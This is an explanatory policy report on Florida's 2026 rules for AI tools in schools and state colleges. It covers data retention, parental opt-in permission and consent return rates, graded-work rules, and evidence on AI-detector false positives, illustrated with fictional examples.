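Districts report each tool's name, grade levels, subjects, frequency of use and duration of student interaction. The rule sets no due date or format and does not define frequency, so one district might count logins while another counts messages, and the department could not compare the two. Even good figures on use would not show whether a tool helps students.

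Districts "are not required" to report information on individual students or teachers, but the rule does not forbid it. Averages can also unintentionally reveal information about individuals. If a small charter school has only one fifth-grade mathematics teacher, its average for fifth-grade mathematics is that teacher's average. To avoid this, the school could combine grades, and a district should report totals for all its schools together.

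### One tool's paperwork

Suppose the district gives Osprey to 200 sixth graders in August 2027. Over four school weeks in September, 180 of them use it in 1,440 sessions totaling 21,600 minutes. Those 180 students average two sessions a week, and the average session lasts 15 minutes.

| Item | Public entry | State report |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Osprey Math | Osprey Math |
| Grade and subject | Grade 6 mathematics | Grade 6 mathematics |
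| Frequency | Not needed | Two sessions a week per active student |
| Duration | Not needed | 15 minutes per session |
| Data collected | Name, school email, typed answers, photos of written work | Not needed |
| Use and sharing | Tutoring and safety alerts; shared only with the company's cloud host; no sale, advertising or model training | Not needed |
| Deletion | Conversations after 35 days; account after the course | Not needed |
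| Links | Terms of service, privacy policy, form for requesting a log | Not needed |

The vendor should calculate the usage totals every month, before it deletes the conversations behind them. The 35-day schedule leaves a few days' margin over the state minimum. For one conversation, it would work like this:

| Date (2027) | Step |
|---|---|
| September 8 | A student asks Osprey how to divide fractions |
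| October 1 | Her father asks to see the log, and the district places a hold on it |
| October 8 | The state's 30-day minimum ends |
| October 13 | The vendor would normally delete the conversation, but the hold prevents this |
| October 31 | The district's deadline for answering the father |

Once the father has seen the log, the district lifts the hold and the vendor deletes the conversation, including any backup copies.

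At 360 sessions a week, Osprey would hold about 1,800 conversations at a time. If it deleted none of them, it would hold nearly 13,000 by the end of a 36-week school year, all of which a hacker could steal.

Section 1006.1494 calls for deletion when the course ends, but the school rule requires the vendor to keep conversations from the last month of the course for longer, up to 30 days after the end for one from the final day. The statute and the rule need not conflict, because the vendor's duty to delete appears to depend on notice from the district. The district can send that notice 30 days after the last session if no parent's request is still open.

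## Telling parents and obtaining their permission

The fictional Osprey Math now has a contract and is on the district's public list, but no sixth grader may open it yet. The school rule gives parents the right to know about each approved tool, to object to its content, and to decide whether their own child uses it directly. News coverage often conflated these rights, and some of it reported the last one backwards.

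The Florida Department of Education text lets parents opt their child *into* using an AI tool and describes an alternative for the child "if they do not opt them in." No sentence explicitly forbids use without permission, but that phrase makes sense only if a child whose parent doesn't respond can't use the tool. In August, WUWF's *Florida eyes AI rules for state colleges* (2026) and CBS News both reported instead that parents could opt their child out. Waagmeester described a process for objecting to AI use, with alternatives, which conflates objecting with giving permission. After the vote, WFTV's *Parents will have to approve AI usage in Florida schools* (2026) correctly reported that parents must give permission.

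| Right | Which tools | Who holds it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Every approved AI instructional tool | Parents | Nothing by itself |
| Objection | Every approved tool, on limited grounds | Parents and other county residents | Access for one child, a grade, a school or the district |
| Permission | Only tools that students use directly | Parents | Access for their own child |

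If a teacher runs a chatbot on the classroom screen and no student uses it directly, parents get the notice and can object, but nobody has to ask their permission.

Andrew Spar, the teachers' union president, told Waagmeester that schools should advise parents of "all potential uses of AI in a public school," but the notice covers only AI instructional tools. Parents may never hear about a lesson planner for teachers or a program that looks for AI-written essays.

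### What the notice must contain

The notice must be in "plain, non-technical language" and include:

- the name of the tool
- the grade levels and subjects
- how students will interact with it, including whether it gives automated feedback or teaches
- how to object to its content
- if students will use it directly, the choice to opt in and information about an alternative without AI

A notice for Osprey could read:

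> **We need your answer about Osprey Math**
>
> Our district has approved Osprey Math, a computer program that uses artificial intelligence (AI), for sixth-grade mathematics. Students type answers or upload photos of their work, and the program replies with hints and feedback. It sometimes makes mistakes.
>
> Your child may use Osprey Math only if you say yes. If you say no or do not reply, your child will practice the same skills with Fraction Steps, a program without AI that checks answers and explains errors. Fraction Steps works at school and at home.
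>
> ☐ Yes, my child may use Osprey Math.
> ☐ No, my child may not use Osprey Math.
>
> Please answer by August 20 on paper, by text message or in the parent portal. You can change your answer at any time.
>
> To object to something Osprey Math shows students, use the objection form on the district's home page. You may also ask to see your child's conversations with the program.

The warning about mistakes and the promise that parents can change their minds go beyond what the rule requires. The rule does not address how long a permission lasts, whether a parent can withdraw it or what happens when two parents disagree, so each district has to decide. It requires districts to "notify parents" as well as keep a public list, which suggests that adding a tool to a web page is not enough.

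The school rule does not limit its parental permission requirement to minors, so on a literal reading an 18-year-old high school senior needs a parent's agreement to use the school's writing tutor. The Florida Senate bill gave its opt-out to the parent of a "minor student."

### Objecting to what a tool produces

Objections under the rule follow the process Florida already uses for books and other classroom materials. The statute, the Florida Senate's *Duties of district school board, district school superintendent; and school principal* (2024), lets any parent or county resident object, although residents without a child in the schools may object to only one item a month. For most classroom materials, the permitted grounds are that the material is pornographic, depicts sexual conduct, does not suit students' needs and comprehension, or is inappropriate for their age, so a general dislike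 of AI is not a valid ground.

The objection process is hard to apply to a chatbot. The Florida Department of Education's *Specific Material Objection Template* (2024) asks whether the person examined the material "in its entirety" and requests page numbers or timestamps for the offending part. Nobody can examine everything a chatbot might write, because it writes something new for every student. The best substitute is probably a copy of the conversation that prompted the complaint.

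An objection can also affect far more children than a refusal of permission. If it alleges pornography or sexual conduct, the school must remove the material within five school days and keep it from all students until the district resolves the objection. An objection to one conversation could therefore take Osprey away from every student in a school, including those whose parents had agreed to it. A parent who disagrees with the district's decision can ask the commissioner to appoint a special magistrate, a lawyer who makes a recommendation to the State Board. The district pays for the magistrate.

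The form also lets a parent ask the district to limit only their own child's access. This is unnecessary for Osprey, since the parent can withhold permission. It matters more for the chatbot on the classroom screen, because the rule gives parents no formal option except an objection. Orange County's schools already have an informal option, and a district spokesperson told WFTV that parents who do not want their child in a particular lesson can tell the teacher. The district will have to change this opt-out for tools that students use directly.

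### An alternative that is "substantively comparable"

Judging by The Capitolist's summary, the version of the rule that circulated in July would have given parents information about non-AI tools but set no standard for those tools. The text put to the vote requires an alternative that is "substantively comparable in instructional quality and access."

The department also dropped parents' option to set time limits. Under the July draft, a parent who agreed to a tool could limit the time a child spent on it, according to FOX 13's *Florida Department of Education to hold online workshop on AI classroom guidelines*. The software already has to measure time for the state report, so a limit would have been easy to program, but teaching would have been harder with students reaching their limits at different points in a lesson. Without this option, a parent who would accept 20 minutes a week but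 not two hours can only approve or refuse the tool as a whole, unless the district voluntarily offers a limit.

The rule does not explain how to judge whether an alternative is comparable. Maya Israel, a University of Florida professor who served on the task force that helped create the guidelines, told WFTV that substitutes are hard to find because AI offers personalization "that didn't exist before." She said schools cannot simply return to pencil and paper because "there's not a one-to-one relationship."

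She is right about the features, but the standard is instructional quality, and the difference in quality may be small. In Oreopoulos and colleagues' Tennessee trial, adding an AI tutor to practice software did not raise scores overall. Ordinary practice software that checks answers and explains errors is therefore a reasonable alternative to many AI tutors. It can adapt to the student, as long as it does not generate new content. Worksheets returned with marks three days later would be much harder to defend as an alternative.

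"Access" should mean that children can use the alternative in the same places and at the same times as the original tool. If Osprey works at home in the evening, its substitute should too. The substitute must also work for students with disabilities.

The school rule has no equivalent of the failed Senate bill's "without penalty" wording. Districts should add it to their policies, because a child given a good alternative could still lose participation points for not using the chatbot.

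### How many parents reply

Most of the research concerns studies and health programs in schools, where "active" consent means parents must opt in and "passive" consent means they can opt out. *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition* (Koning and van der Rijst, 2026) cites a review of 11 studies that found participation of 30% to 60% with active consent and 90% to 100% with passive consent. A larger review of mental health screening in schools found participation of 55% to 58% with active consent and 90% to 96% with passive consent.

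An Australian project came close to isolating the effect of the consent method. For *Active (Opt-In) Consent Underestimates Mean BMI-z and the Prevalence of Overweight*, Strugnell, Orellana and colleagues (2018) measured the height and weight of children in grades 4 and 6. They required parents to opt in one year and let them opt out the next, in randomly chosen schools from the same areas. Participation rose from 36% with opt-in consent to about 85% with opt-out consent.

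The lowest figures come from Washington, D.C., where the school system offered parents text messages about missed classes and low grades. *Simplification and defaults affect adoption and impact of technology*, by Bergman, Lasky-Fink and Rogers, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 6,976 students to different ways of signing up their parents. Fewer than 1% of parents enrolled when they had to go online with a password from the school. About 11% did when they could reply to a text, and 95% stayed in when the school enrolled them automatically. A Florida district should do better than 11%, because this was an optional service for adults and no teacher was reminding parents to return a form. Still, the study suggests that a single text message may not be enough to get most parents to respond.

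The best guide is Florida's own experience in 2022, when several districts responded to the state's parental rights legislation by requiring written permission before a school nurse could give a child a Band-Aid or an ice pack. *Citing parental rights law, schools say some kids can’t be treated* (Kokal, 2022) reported that at the end of August, some 57,000 of Palm Beach County's roughly 167,000 students had no form on file, and the parents of just over 3,300 had refused. About 64% of students therefore had permission, and there were about 17 unreturned forms for every refusal.

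Those figures date from the first weeks of the school year, so they probably improved. Schools can also get more forms back by pressing parents for them. WPTV's *Thousands of Palm Beach County students can't receive basic medical care* reported that one elementary school got about 80% of its forms back after the principal printed them on green paper, compared with about 60% across the district. However, Palm Beach parents had more reason to return their form promptly than parents have with the Osprey form, because a parent who forgot it might have to leave work to collect a child with a headache. Forgetting the Osprey form has no such consequence.

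The evidence on which families do not reply is mixed. In Washington, parents who signed up on their own tended to have higher-achieving children and to be more involved in their children's schooling already. The Australian opt-in missed heavier children, especially girls. *Determining stakeholder priorities and core components for school-based identification* cites a mental health screening program in which participation fell from 85% to 66% after schools switched to opt-in, and fell most among the students at greatest risk. The paper suggests that such declines may be due to practical trouble with returning forms rather than opposition.

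Koning and van der Rijst found a different pattern. After a Dutch school switched to active consent for a survey on alcohol, only 50.9% of 691 students had permission and took part. The rest were more often older, female and in higher academic tracks. They also drank more and perceived looser rules about alcohol at home, but the researchers concluded that they were not particularly an at-risk group. Students aged 16 and over could decline for themselves, so these differences may partly reflect students' choices rather than their parents'. A district should check its own records rather than assume that the missing forms will come from its poorest families.

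### A class of 25 with 15 permissions

Suppose 15 of the 25 students in a sixth-grade class have permission to use Osprey. That share is realistic. In *Stakeholder Attitudes Toward the Implementation of School-Based, Universal, Mental Health Screening*, most of the 15 participating schools reported that about 60% of students returned their opt-in forms.

The 15 students may log in, and the other ten use Fraction Steps, whether a parent refused or the form wasn't returned. At the Palm Beach ratio, probably no more than one of the ten families would have refused.

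For 20 minutes of practice on dividing fractions, the teacher needs a current list of which students have permission, the same eight problems in both programs, and a short quiz without AI for all 25 students at the end. The teacher also has to stop students from sharing accounts, because a girl without permission who types a question into her partner's account is using the tool directly.

If Fraction Steps checks the answers, most of the extra work is in setting up the lesson, but if the alternative is on paper, somebody has to mark it. At 15 seconds per answer, marking eight problems takes two minutes per student. Marking ten students' work would therefore take 20 minutes, the entire practice period, when the teacher is also supposed to be watching the 15 students using Osprey.

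| Permission rate | Students on Osprey | Students on the alternative | Marking by hand | Where a similar rate occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 24 | 1 | 2 minutes | Bergman and colleagues, automatic enrollment |
| 80% | 20 | 5 | 10 minutes | WPTV, forms returned at the school with green forms |
| 60% | 15 | 10 | 20 minutes | Most of the 15 screening schools |
| 36% | 9 | 16 | 32 minutes | Strugnell and colleagues, opt-in |
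| 11% | 3 | 22 | 44 minutes | Bergman and colleagues, reply by text |

With 20 permissions, a teacher can manage both groups fairly easily. With nine, planning the lesson around the alternative and dropping Osprey would make more sense, and the rule doesn't prevent this. The nine families who said yes would then lose the tool too. WFTV's *Florida approves new AI rules for classrooms* (2026) identified the same difficulty for tools that become part of an assignment or a class's routine.

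Unreturned permission forms are a bigger problem when a class uses several tools. In a class of 25 that uses three tools, each with its own form and a 60% return rate, 15 students could use all three if the same families returned every form, but only about five could if forms went missing at random. A single form with a separate yes or no for each tool avoids much of the problem.

Some Florida districts used blanket consent forms for school health services at the start of the year, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *The Impact of State Parental Rights Legislation on Delivery of School Health Services* (2026). Blanket consent to "any AI tool" would be risky because the AI rule ties the parent's choice to a notice that names the tool. If a district approved another tool in February, it would need to send parents a new notice and get a new answer.

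### Parental rights against equal access

Commissioner Henry Mack defended the opt-in as a matter of parents' authority. WFTV reported him saying that parents "need to be at the table" so that they can make "an affirmative decision" about AI. The argument is persuasive because parents who don't object may not have agreed. The notice may have gone to a spam folder or been in a language they don't read. Under an opt-out, their child would still start sending schoolwork to a company they had never heard of.

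Parents seem to support opt-in consent. In *Parents' perceptions of parental consent procedures for social science research*, van Woudenberg, Rozendaal and Buijzen (2023) showed 156 parents videos of classroom research. The parents rated active (opt-in) consent as more appropriate for most types of research, but for secondary school students they rated passive (opt-out) consent about as appropriate for several types, including questionnaires. The survey was small and did not concern ordinary lessons, but it suggests that parents may care less about an opt-in as children get older. Florida's rule sets the same requirement for kindergartners and high school juniors.

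The problem with Mack's argument is that an unreturned form is not an affirmative decision either. Among the Palm Beach parents who did answer, about 3% refused. If the silent parents held the same views, about 1,700 of the 57,000 would have said no and more than 55,000 would have said yes. The opt-in would have protected the parents who objected by denying the rest what they wanted. AI will probably draw more refusals than ice packs, and silent parents may differ from those who reply. But even if a quarter of the silent parents opposed Osprey, three out of four children excluded by a missing form would have had willing parents.

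Keith Oswald, then Palm Beach's chief of equity and wellness, made the equal-access argument about the nurse forms. He told a district committee that the missing forms mostly came from "more marginalized communities" and blamed communication problems and language gaps, Kokal reported. Parents without a printer or reliable internet also had more trouble returning the forms. This was an impression rather than a count, though the Washington results are consistent with it.

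It is much less certain what those children would lose. In Washington, automatic enrollment raised students' grade point averages by about 0.06 points, while neither opt-in method produced a reliable gain. But the Tennessee results suggest that a child who uses good practice software for the year instead of an AI tutor may lose little or nothing. Students who miss out on an ordinary chatbot that gives away answers may even be better off. With the tools that researchers have tested so far, the rule will therefore probably make access to AI unequal without making learning unequal. That would change if a district found a tutor that clearly worked, because the district would then find it harder to call its alternative comparable.

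Israel said there had been a debate over whether parents should opt in or out. The positions of Florida's organized parents' groups on this are unconfirmed.

Districts can reduce the conflict without changing the rule, which does not prescribe how parents must answer. A school could accept a yes by phone or text, in the family's own language, and keep a record. The Palm Beach nurses could not accept consent by phone. Sarasota County told FOX 13 that it would track permissions in its existing student information system. Such a system should record "no" separately from "no reply," so that staff call only parents who have not replied.

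Administrators may also overestimate how many parents will give permission. Bergman and colleagues asked 130 superintendents, principals and family engagement coordinators to guess how many parents had signed up through the standard opt-in, and the guesses were about 40 percentage points too high. A district that buys an Osprey license for every sixth grader before it counts the forms could pay for two unused licenses out of every five.

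## Setting rules for graded work in schools and state colleges

A parent's permission gives a student access to an approved tool but does not settle whether the student may use that tool, or any other AI, on graded work. The State Board's school rule sets no default and lists subjects that a district's policy must address, while its college rule bans AI on graded work unless the instructor permits it.

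### When the instructions do not mention AI

The Florida Department of Education text requires school districts to address plagiarism, "permissible classroom usage" and "verification of student authored work." Where appropriate, districts must also let students demonstrate mastery, including through drafts, reflection on their use of AI, and work without AI. A district could write detailed rules on all of this or leave nearly everything to teachers.

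The clause concerns integrity "in the use of AI instructional tools," which are tools the school supplies, so it doesn't cover a student who uses a chatbot on a personal phone to write an essay. Districts should write their policies to cover any AI.

The college rule, the Florida Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Policies in Florida College System Institutions*, requires trustees to prohibit students from using AI "to work on a graded assignment or assessment" unless the instructor explicitly permits it. If the instructions do not mention AI, students may not use it, even if the tool is on the college's approved list. Instructors can permit as much AI use as they like. The permission does not have to be in writing, but if an instructor gives it only aloud, there may later be a dispute about what was permitted.

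In schools, the rules on using AI for graded work depend on the district, and often on its code of student conduct. Curran and Goo (2025), in *Disciplining AI Use*, read the 2024-25 codes of Florida's 67 county districts and six special districts. Only 17 of the 73 codes mentioned AI. None of those 17 banned it completely, and 16 listed possible punishments. AI was mentioned in 41% of urban districts' codes but in no rural district's code. Some districts may have had separate AI guidance, which the study did not cover.

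The codes that did mention AI set different defaults. Hernando County prohibited using AI to complete assignments "without teacher permission," much as the college rule does. Volusia County allowed students to use AI to brainstorm, get help with difficult texts and improve their grammar, unless the teacher prohibited it for that assignment. Martin County's code listed "the use of Artificial Intelligence for academic purposes" under cheating, but it is unclear whether the word "unauthorized" in the same sentence applies to AI.

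For an essay whose instructions do not mention AI, the results would be:

| Help from AI | Hernando code | Volusia code | College rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | Probably banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Explaining a difficult source | Unclear | Allowed | Probably banned |
| Improving grammar | Probably banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Writing a paragraph to hand in as the student's own | Banned | Banned | Banned |

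Students may be punished for misusing AI even if their school's code does not mention it. Curran and Goo describe a case from Hingham High School in Massachusetts, where students could use AI to brainstorm and find sources. The school accused one student of copying AI text, including citations to publications that did not exist, and gave him a failing grade and a Saturday detention. He argued that the handbook did not mention AI. A federal court sided with the school based on its existing rules against plagiarism and unauthorized technology. The decision does not bind Florida courts, but it suggests that a district with an old code could still punish obvious copying. It gives much less guidance on using AI for grammar help.

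### Why "using AI" is hard to define

The college rule defines AI broadly enough to cover systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions." A spelling checker recommends a word, a phone keyboard predicts the next one, and a search engine decides which pages to put first. Read literally, the rule requires students to get the instructor's permission for all three. The board probably did not intend this, but the text has no exception for everyday software. The school rule avoids some of the problem because its duties cover only generative AI.

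Search summaries are harder to write rules for. A student who looks up when the Everglades became a national park may see an AI-written answer above the links without asking for one. Because students can't reliably avoid seeing these summaries, a workable rule would only prohibit citing or copying them.

A word processor may have a button that fixes commas next to one that rewrites paragraphs, and students may not know which uses AI. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) raise the same difficulty with Grammarly, a writing assistant. They suggest that institutions respond differently to text written entirely by AI, human drafts that AI rephrased, and drafts in which AI only corrected grammar.

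Instructions are clearer if they name the kind of help rather than the software. "You may correct spelling, but software may not write or rephrase your sentences" will still make sense after the software is updated. Because permission has to come from the instructor, college trustees cannot declare grammar checkers acceptable in every course, but they could offer a standard statement for instructors to adopt. They should also provide for students with disabilities who write by dictation or with word prediction, because federal law may require the college to allow such software even if an instructor objects.

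### Instructions for one essay

Suppose Lucía, an eleventh grader whose first language is Spanish, has to write 1,000 words on why Florida drained parts of the Everglades. She might get this assignment in her high school history class or in a dual enrollment course at a state college. The same instructions could serve for both:

> You may use AI to explain a source and to correct spelling and grammar. AI may not outline your essay, or write or rephrase your sentences. Write in the class document so that it saves your drafts. At the end, list any AI you used and what it did. On the day the essay is due, you will write about your argument in class for 15 minutes, without AI. I may also ask you to talk with me about your essay.

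In the college course, the opening sentence gives the explicit permission the rule requires. Without it, Lucía could not use AI even to correct her grammar. In the high school class, the sentence makes clear what the district's code allows.

The saved drafts, the list of AI uses and the in-class writing match the methods that the school rule suggests. The college rule requires none of them, so a college instructor would add them by choice.

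Talking to every student for five minutes would take just over two hours for a class of 25, and a teacher with six such classes would need 12.5 hours for one assignment. The teacher could instead read the in-class writing and talk with a few students, choosing some of them at random so that being invited does not amount to an accusation.

### How often detectors are wrong

Neither rule mentions AI detectors, which are programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text. A district could still choose one as its way of verifying authorship, and AI use is common among students. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* cites a 2026 survey in which 94% of British undergraduates used generative AI for assessed work. The share who put AI text directly into their submissions rose from 3% in 2024 to 12%.

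American students may use AI more than students overseas. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reported that 19.4% at US institutions passed Turnitin's threshold of 80% AI writing, about double the rate overseas. The figure comes from a detector that Turnitin sells, and it includes the detector's mistakes. Comparable numbers for Florida's students are unconfirmed.

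An AI detector can label human writing as AI (a false positive) or AI writing as human (a miss). In recent tests, the leading commercial detectors produced few false positives. Jabarian and Imas ran 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 through three of them, and none flagged more than about 1% of the medium and long texts in any genre as AI. RoBERTa, an open-source detector, flagged between 31% and 78%, depending on the genre.

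Epoch AI, a research organization, tested the versions of AI detectors available in June 2026 on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.6%.

Those passages came from professional writers, not students. Evidence on students' own work is more mixed:

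- *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled them "AI," but GPTZero's false positives rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence results also counted.
- *Trusting AI to detect AI* (2026) tested 13 detectors on over 280,000 samples of student work. They did acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on short coursework and computer code.
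- Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reported a test of Turnitin on 81 sample essays. It flagged no fully human essay, but it tended to overstate light AI use and understate heavy use.

Misses are much more common, and their frequency depends on how the student used AI. Epoch AI found that the three detectors missed at most 1% of AI text written from a simple prompt, but 10% to 18% when the AI imitated a particular author's style. Detectors can also fail as soon as a new model is released. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 AI models rewrite scientific abstracts. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Meta's newer Muse-Glimmer, while wrongly flagging only one of 5,000 human abstracts. Pangram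 retired the tested version on September 30, so these figures describe a version that schools can no longer use.

### Students writing in a second language

The best-known evidence of bias dates from 2023. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, according to Do. The same tools did far better on essays by American eighth graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) adds that the detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often after ChatGPT improved their vocabulary. Students who wrote without help were therefore at greater risk of being flagged than students who let AI polish their work.

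Newer results vary widely by product. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers wrote before ChatGPT, and found false-positive rates from 0.0% to 100%. After a human professional edited the manuscripts, the false-positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6% for one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, and fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for another, MAGE. These detectors were evidently responding to style as well as authorship.

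*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports Turnitin's position that the gap between native and non-native writers exists only in texts under 300 words. It also notes anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic students' writing for AI. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues that carefully built detectors need not be biased against second-language writers. The 61% figure is therefore a poor guide to the best current products. But their performance on essays by Florida's English learners is unconfirmed, and a district should check it before using one on Lucía's work.

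If 1,000 students each wrote one essay honestly, these rates would produce the following number of false accusations:

| Detector and source of the rate | False-positive rate | Honest students flagged per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, scientific abstracts (Nakajima and Mizuno) | 0.02% | Fewer than 1 |
| Turnitin, company's target (Times Higher Education) | Under 1% | Fewer than 10 |
| Originality.ai, professional writing (Epoch AI) | 3.8% | 38 |
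| Fast-DetectGPT, unedited second-language manuscripts (Park and colleagues) | 25.2% | 252 |
| Average of seven detectors in 2023, TOEFL essays (Do) | 61% | 610 |

Students write more than one essay, though. If errors were random, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate that checked ten essays per student would wrongly flag about 96 of the 1,000 students at least once. If its errors depend on a student's writing style, it would wrongly flag fewer students, but the same ones repeatedly.

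The share of accusations that are wrong also depends on how many students cheat. Suppose 120 of 1,000 students hand in AI text. With Originality.ai's 3.8% false-positive rate and 18% miss rate, a school would catch about 98 of them and wrongly flag about 34 of the 880 honest students, so about one accusation in four would be false.

### What a detector score can add

A detector can mislead a teacher even without a false positive, because a high score does not show whether AI supplied the essay or only improved its wording. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model polish published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the polished versions and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%, depending on when the originals appeared. The model rewrote the prose rather than only correcting grammar, so the result does not show how often detectors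 would flag work after permitted spelling help.

Karr and colleagues then put the AI versions through a "humanizer," a program that disguises AI text, and the detectors caught about 4% of them or fewer. Jabarian and Imas had found in 2025 that Pangram could still detect AI text disguised by a different humanizer. A school cannot count on either result lasting, and a student who sets out to cheat can try several humanizers.

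There is still a reasonable case for using detectors as one signal among several. Teachers will suspect some essays even without a detector, and nobody measures how often those suspicions are wrong. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution set a cap on false positives, then choose a detector that can meet it. At a cap of 0.5%, or five honest students per 1,000, only Pangram still caught AI text reliably in their test. Lucky Atamhenwan, who ran the Turnitin test, would treat a score above 60% as a key indicator to weigh alongside the institution's policies and the student's openness about AI. Turnitin's vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, told Times Higher Education that a result should start a conversation between teacher and student.

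Opponents reply that nobody can check a detector's score. A plagiarism checker shows the teacher the matching source, but an AI detector gives only an estimate. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (2026) argues on these grounds that detectors violate procedural fairness and that schools should not use them at all. In *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026), a university committee rejected detector output as evidence of misconduct. Engineering professor Patrick Traynor and colleagues at the University of Florida studied the tools on scientific writing and found them "poorly suited" to academic use, according to the university's *Watching the detectors* (2026).

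These objections rule out using a score as proof, but they are weaker against using it as a reason to look at an essay's drafts. Seminole State College's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a procedure adopted before the college rule, takes a middle position by forbidding accusations that rely "solely" on a detector. That word leaves a loophole, because a teacher who sees a high score may then find the essay suspiciously smooth and count that impression as a second piece of evidence. A stronger policy would require evidence that would be convincing if nobody had run the detector.

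Other evidence has limits too. A draft history can show an essay growing over a week, but a student can retype a chatbot's text gradually, and an honest student may paste in a paragraph from private notes. Writing in class is harder to fake, though a nervous student or an English learner may write much worse under a time limit than at home. A student who knows the subject may still struggle to explain it in an oral exam.

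The University of Kentucky's teaching center, CELT, calls direct observation the only concrete way to verify whether a student used AI, and warns that extra checkpoints burden both students and instructors. It is unconfirmed how often teachers reach the wrong conclusion from draft histories or oral exams. One advantage of these methods over an AI-detector score is that students can see the evidence and respond to it.

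### A dispute over Lucía's essay

Suppose a detector rates Lucía's essay as 92% AI. Her teacher should first check that the district has approved the detector, because pasting an essay into a free website can disclose a student's work to a company that has no contract with the school. The teacher then opens the draft history, which shows nine writing sessions over six days and one pasted block of 180 words.

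Lucía can explain her argument and find the page in each source that supports it. She says she wrote the pasted passage in Spanish and translated it with an AI tool, which she left off her list because she didn't think of translation as AI. Her Spanish notes match the passage. AI had produced some of the wording, but far less than the detector's score of 92%, and the ideas were hers.

She still broke the instructions, because software wrote the English sentences. The high school teacher could have her rewrite the passage and correct her list, if the district's code allows it. Hernando's 2024-25 code was stricter. For a first offense in grades 6 to 12, it called for notice to parents, a warning or detention, and a zero or reduced credit. Rewriting 180 words seems more proportionate in a history class. A lower mark would be easier to defend in an English class, where her sentences are part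 of the grade.

In the college course, the instructor had not permitted translation, so Lucía also violated the ban. Seminole State would handle the matter through its student conduct process. If the instructions had not mentioned AI, her admission that she used a grammar checker would have been enough to show a violation, even if she had written every sentence herself. The college rule makes such cases easier to decide, but it also gives students a reason not to disclose what they used. Neither the college rule nor the school rule sets a standard of proof or grants a right of appeal, so local policies have to supply both.

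If Lucía had used a chatbot supplied by her high school, its 30-day log might have shown that it had only explained a source. The school rule doesn't list investigating cheating as a reason for districts to review these logs, so a district that plans to use them that way should tell students beforehand. If a teacher takes five weeks to grade the essays, the vendor may have already deleted the conversations.

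## Writing AI policies at state colleges and universities

The ban on unpermitted AI would apply to Lucía's dual enrollment course only through a policy that her college's trustees adopt. The college rule also requires those trustees to cover five other subjects. University trustees would have less to write about AI, because the university regulation requires only a disclosure on each syllabus. That regulation has also moved more slowly than the college rule.

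### What college trustees must cover

The Florida Department of Education text requires each college's trustees to adopt "one or more policies" on six subjects:

| Subject | What the policy must do | What the trustees still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | Follow FERPA, the Copyright Act of 1976 and other laws on privacy and intellectual property | What people may enter into which tools |
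| Minors | Notify parents if their child will directly use an AI instructional tool | When to notify them and what to tell them |
| Graded work | Ban AI unless the instructor explicitly permits it | Penalties, proof and appeals |
| Approved tools | Cover approved instructional and business tools and their approved uses | How to test a tool and whether to publish the list |
| People covered | Apply to students, faculty, staff, administrators and guests | How to enforce the policy against each group |
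| AI literacy | Include an approved definition or framework | Which one to use and where to teach it |

The clause on legal compliance adds no new law, so a policy that only repeats it would not help an academic adviser decide whether to paste a student's transcript into a chatbot. The adviser needs to know which products the college has under contract and which records may go into them. Instructors need similar advice on copyright before they upload a publisher's test questions or a student's essay.

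The rules do not define "business tools," which presumably means software that employees use to run the college, such as a program that transcribes meetings or answers questions about financial aid. Because the policy must cover approved uses as well as approved products, trustees could let staff use a chatbot to draft announcements but not to rank job applicants.

The list of instructional tools could be long because the college definition is not limited to generative AI. But colleges have much less to check than school districts. The college rule does not require them to review a tool's accuracy or evidence, keep 30 days of conversations, or stop vendors from training commercial models on student data. A college that wants these protections must add them to its own policy and contracts.

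The rule is slightly inconsistent about who must follow the policies. Its list of people covered omits contractors, but a later clause requires colleges to reflect the policies in documents for "students, employees, contractors, and guests." Trustees should name contractors in their policies, because an outside tutoring company may handle a lot of student work. They should also name teachers who teach dual enrollment courses at their high schools, since these teachers usually work for a school district. Guests are harder to regulate because a college can set conditions for using its computers and network but can't send a visitor through the student conduct process.

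The policy must address what AI literacy means for students' education and careers and how students can build AI skills "proactively." Colleges "may consult" the US Department of Labor's AI Literacy Framework, published as Training and Employment Notice 07-25. The rule also incorporates the framework by reference, which in Florida makes the version that existed when the agency adopted the rule part of the rule. Because the rule says "may," colleges can still choose another framework. They should check whether a labor agency's framework deals well enough with academic work, such as judging the sources for a history essay.

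The literacy clause is also in tension with the ban on unpermitted AI, because students cannot build AI skills through graded work if every instructor leaves the default ban in place. A college that is serious about literacy will need some courses in which instructors permit or require AI.

### What notice gives the parents of dual enrollment students

Mack and Rodrigues reported more than 130,000 dual enrollment students, an average of about 4,600 per college. Together they equal roughly a fifth of the colleges' total enrollment a year earlier. Some were already 18, but teaching minors is clearly a large part of the colleges' work.

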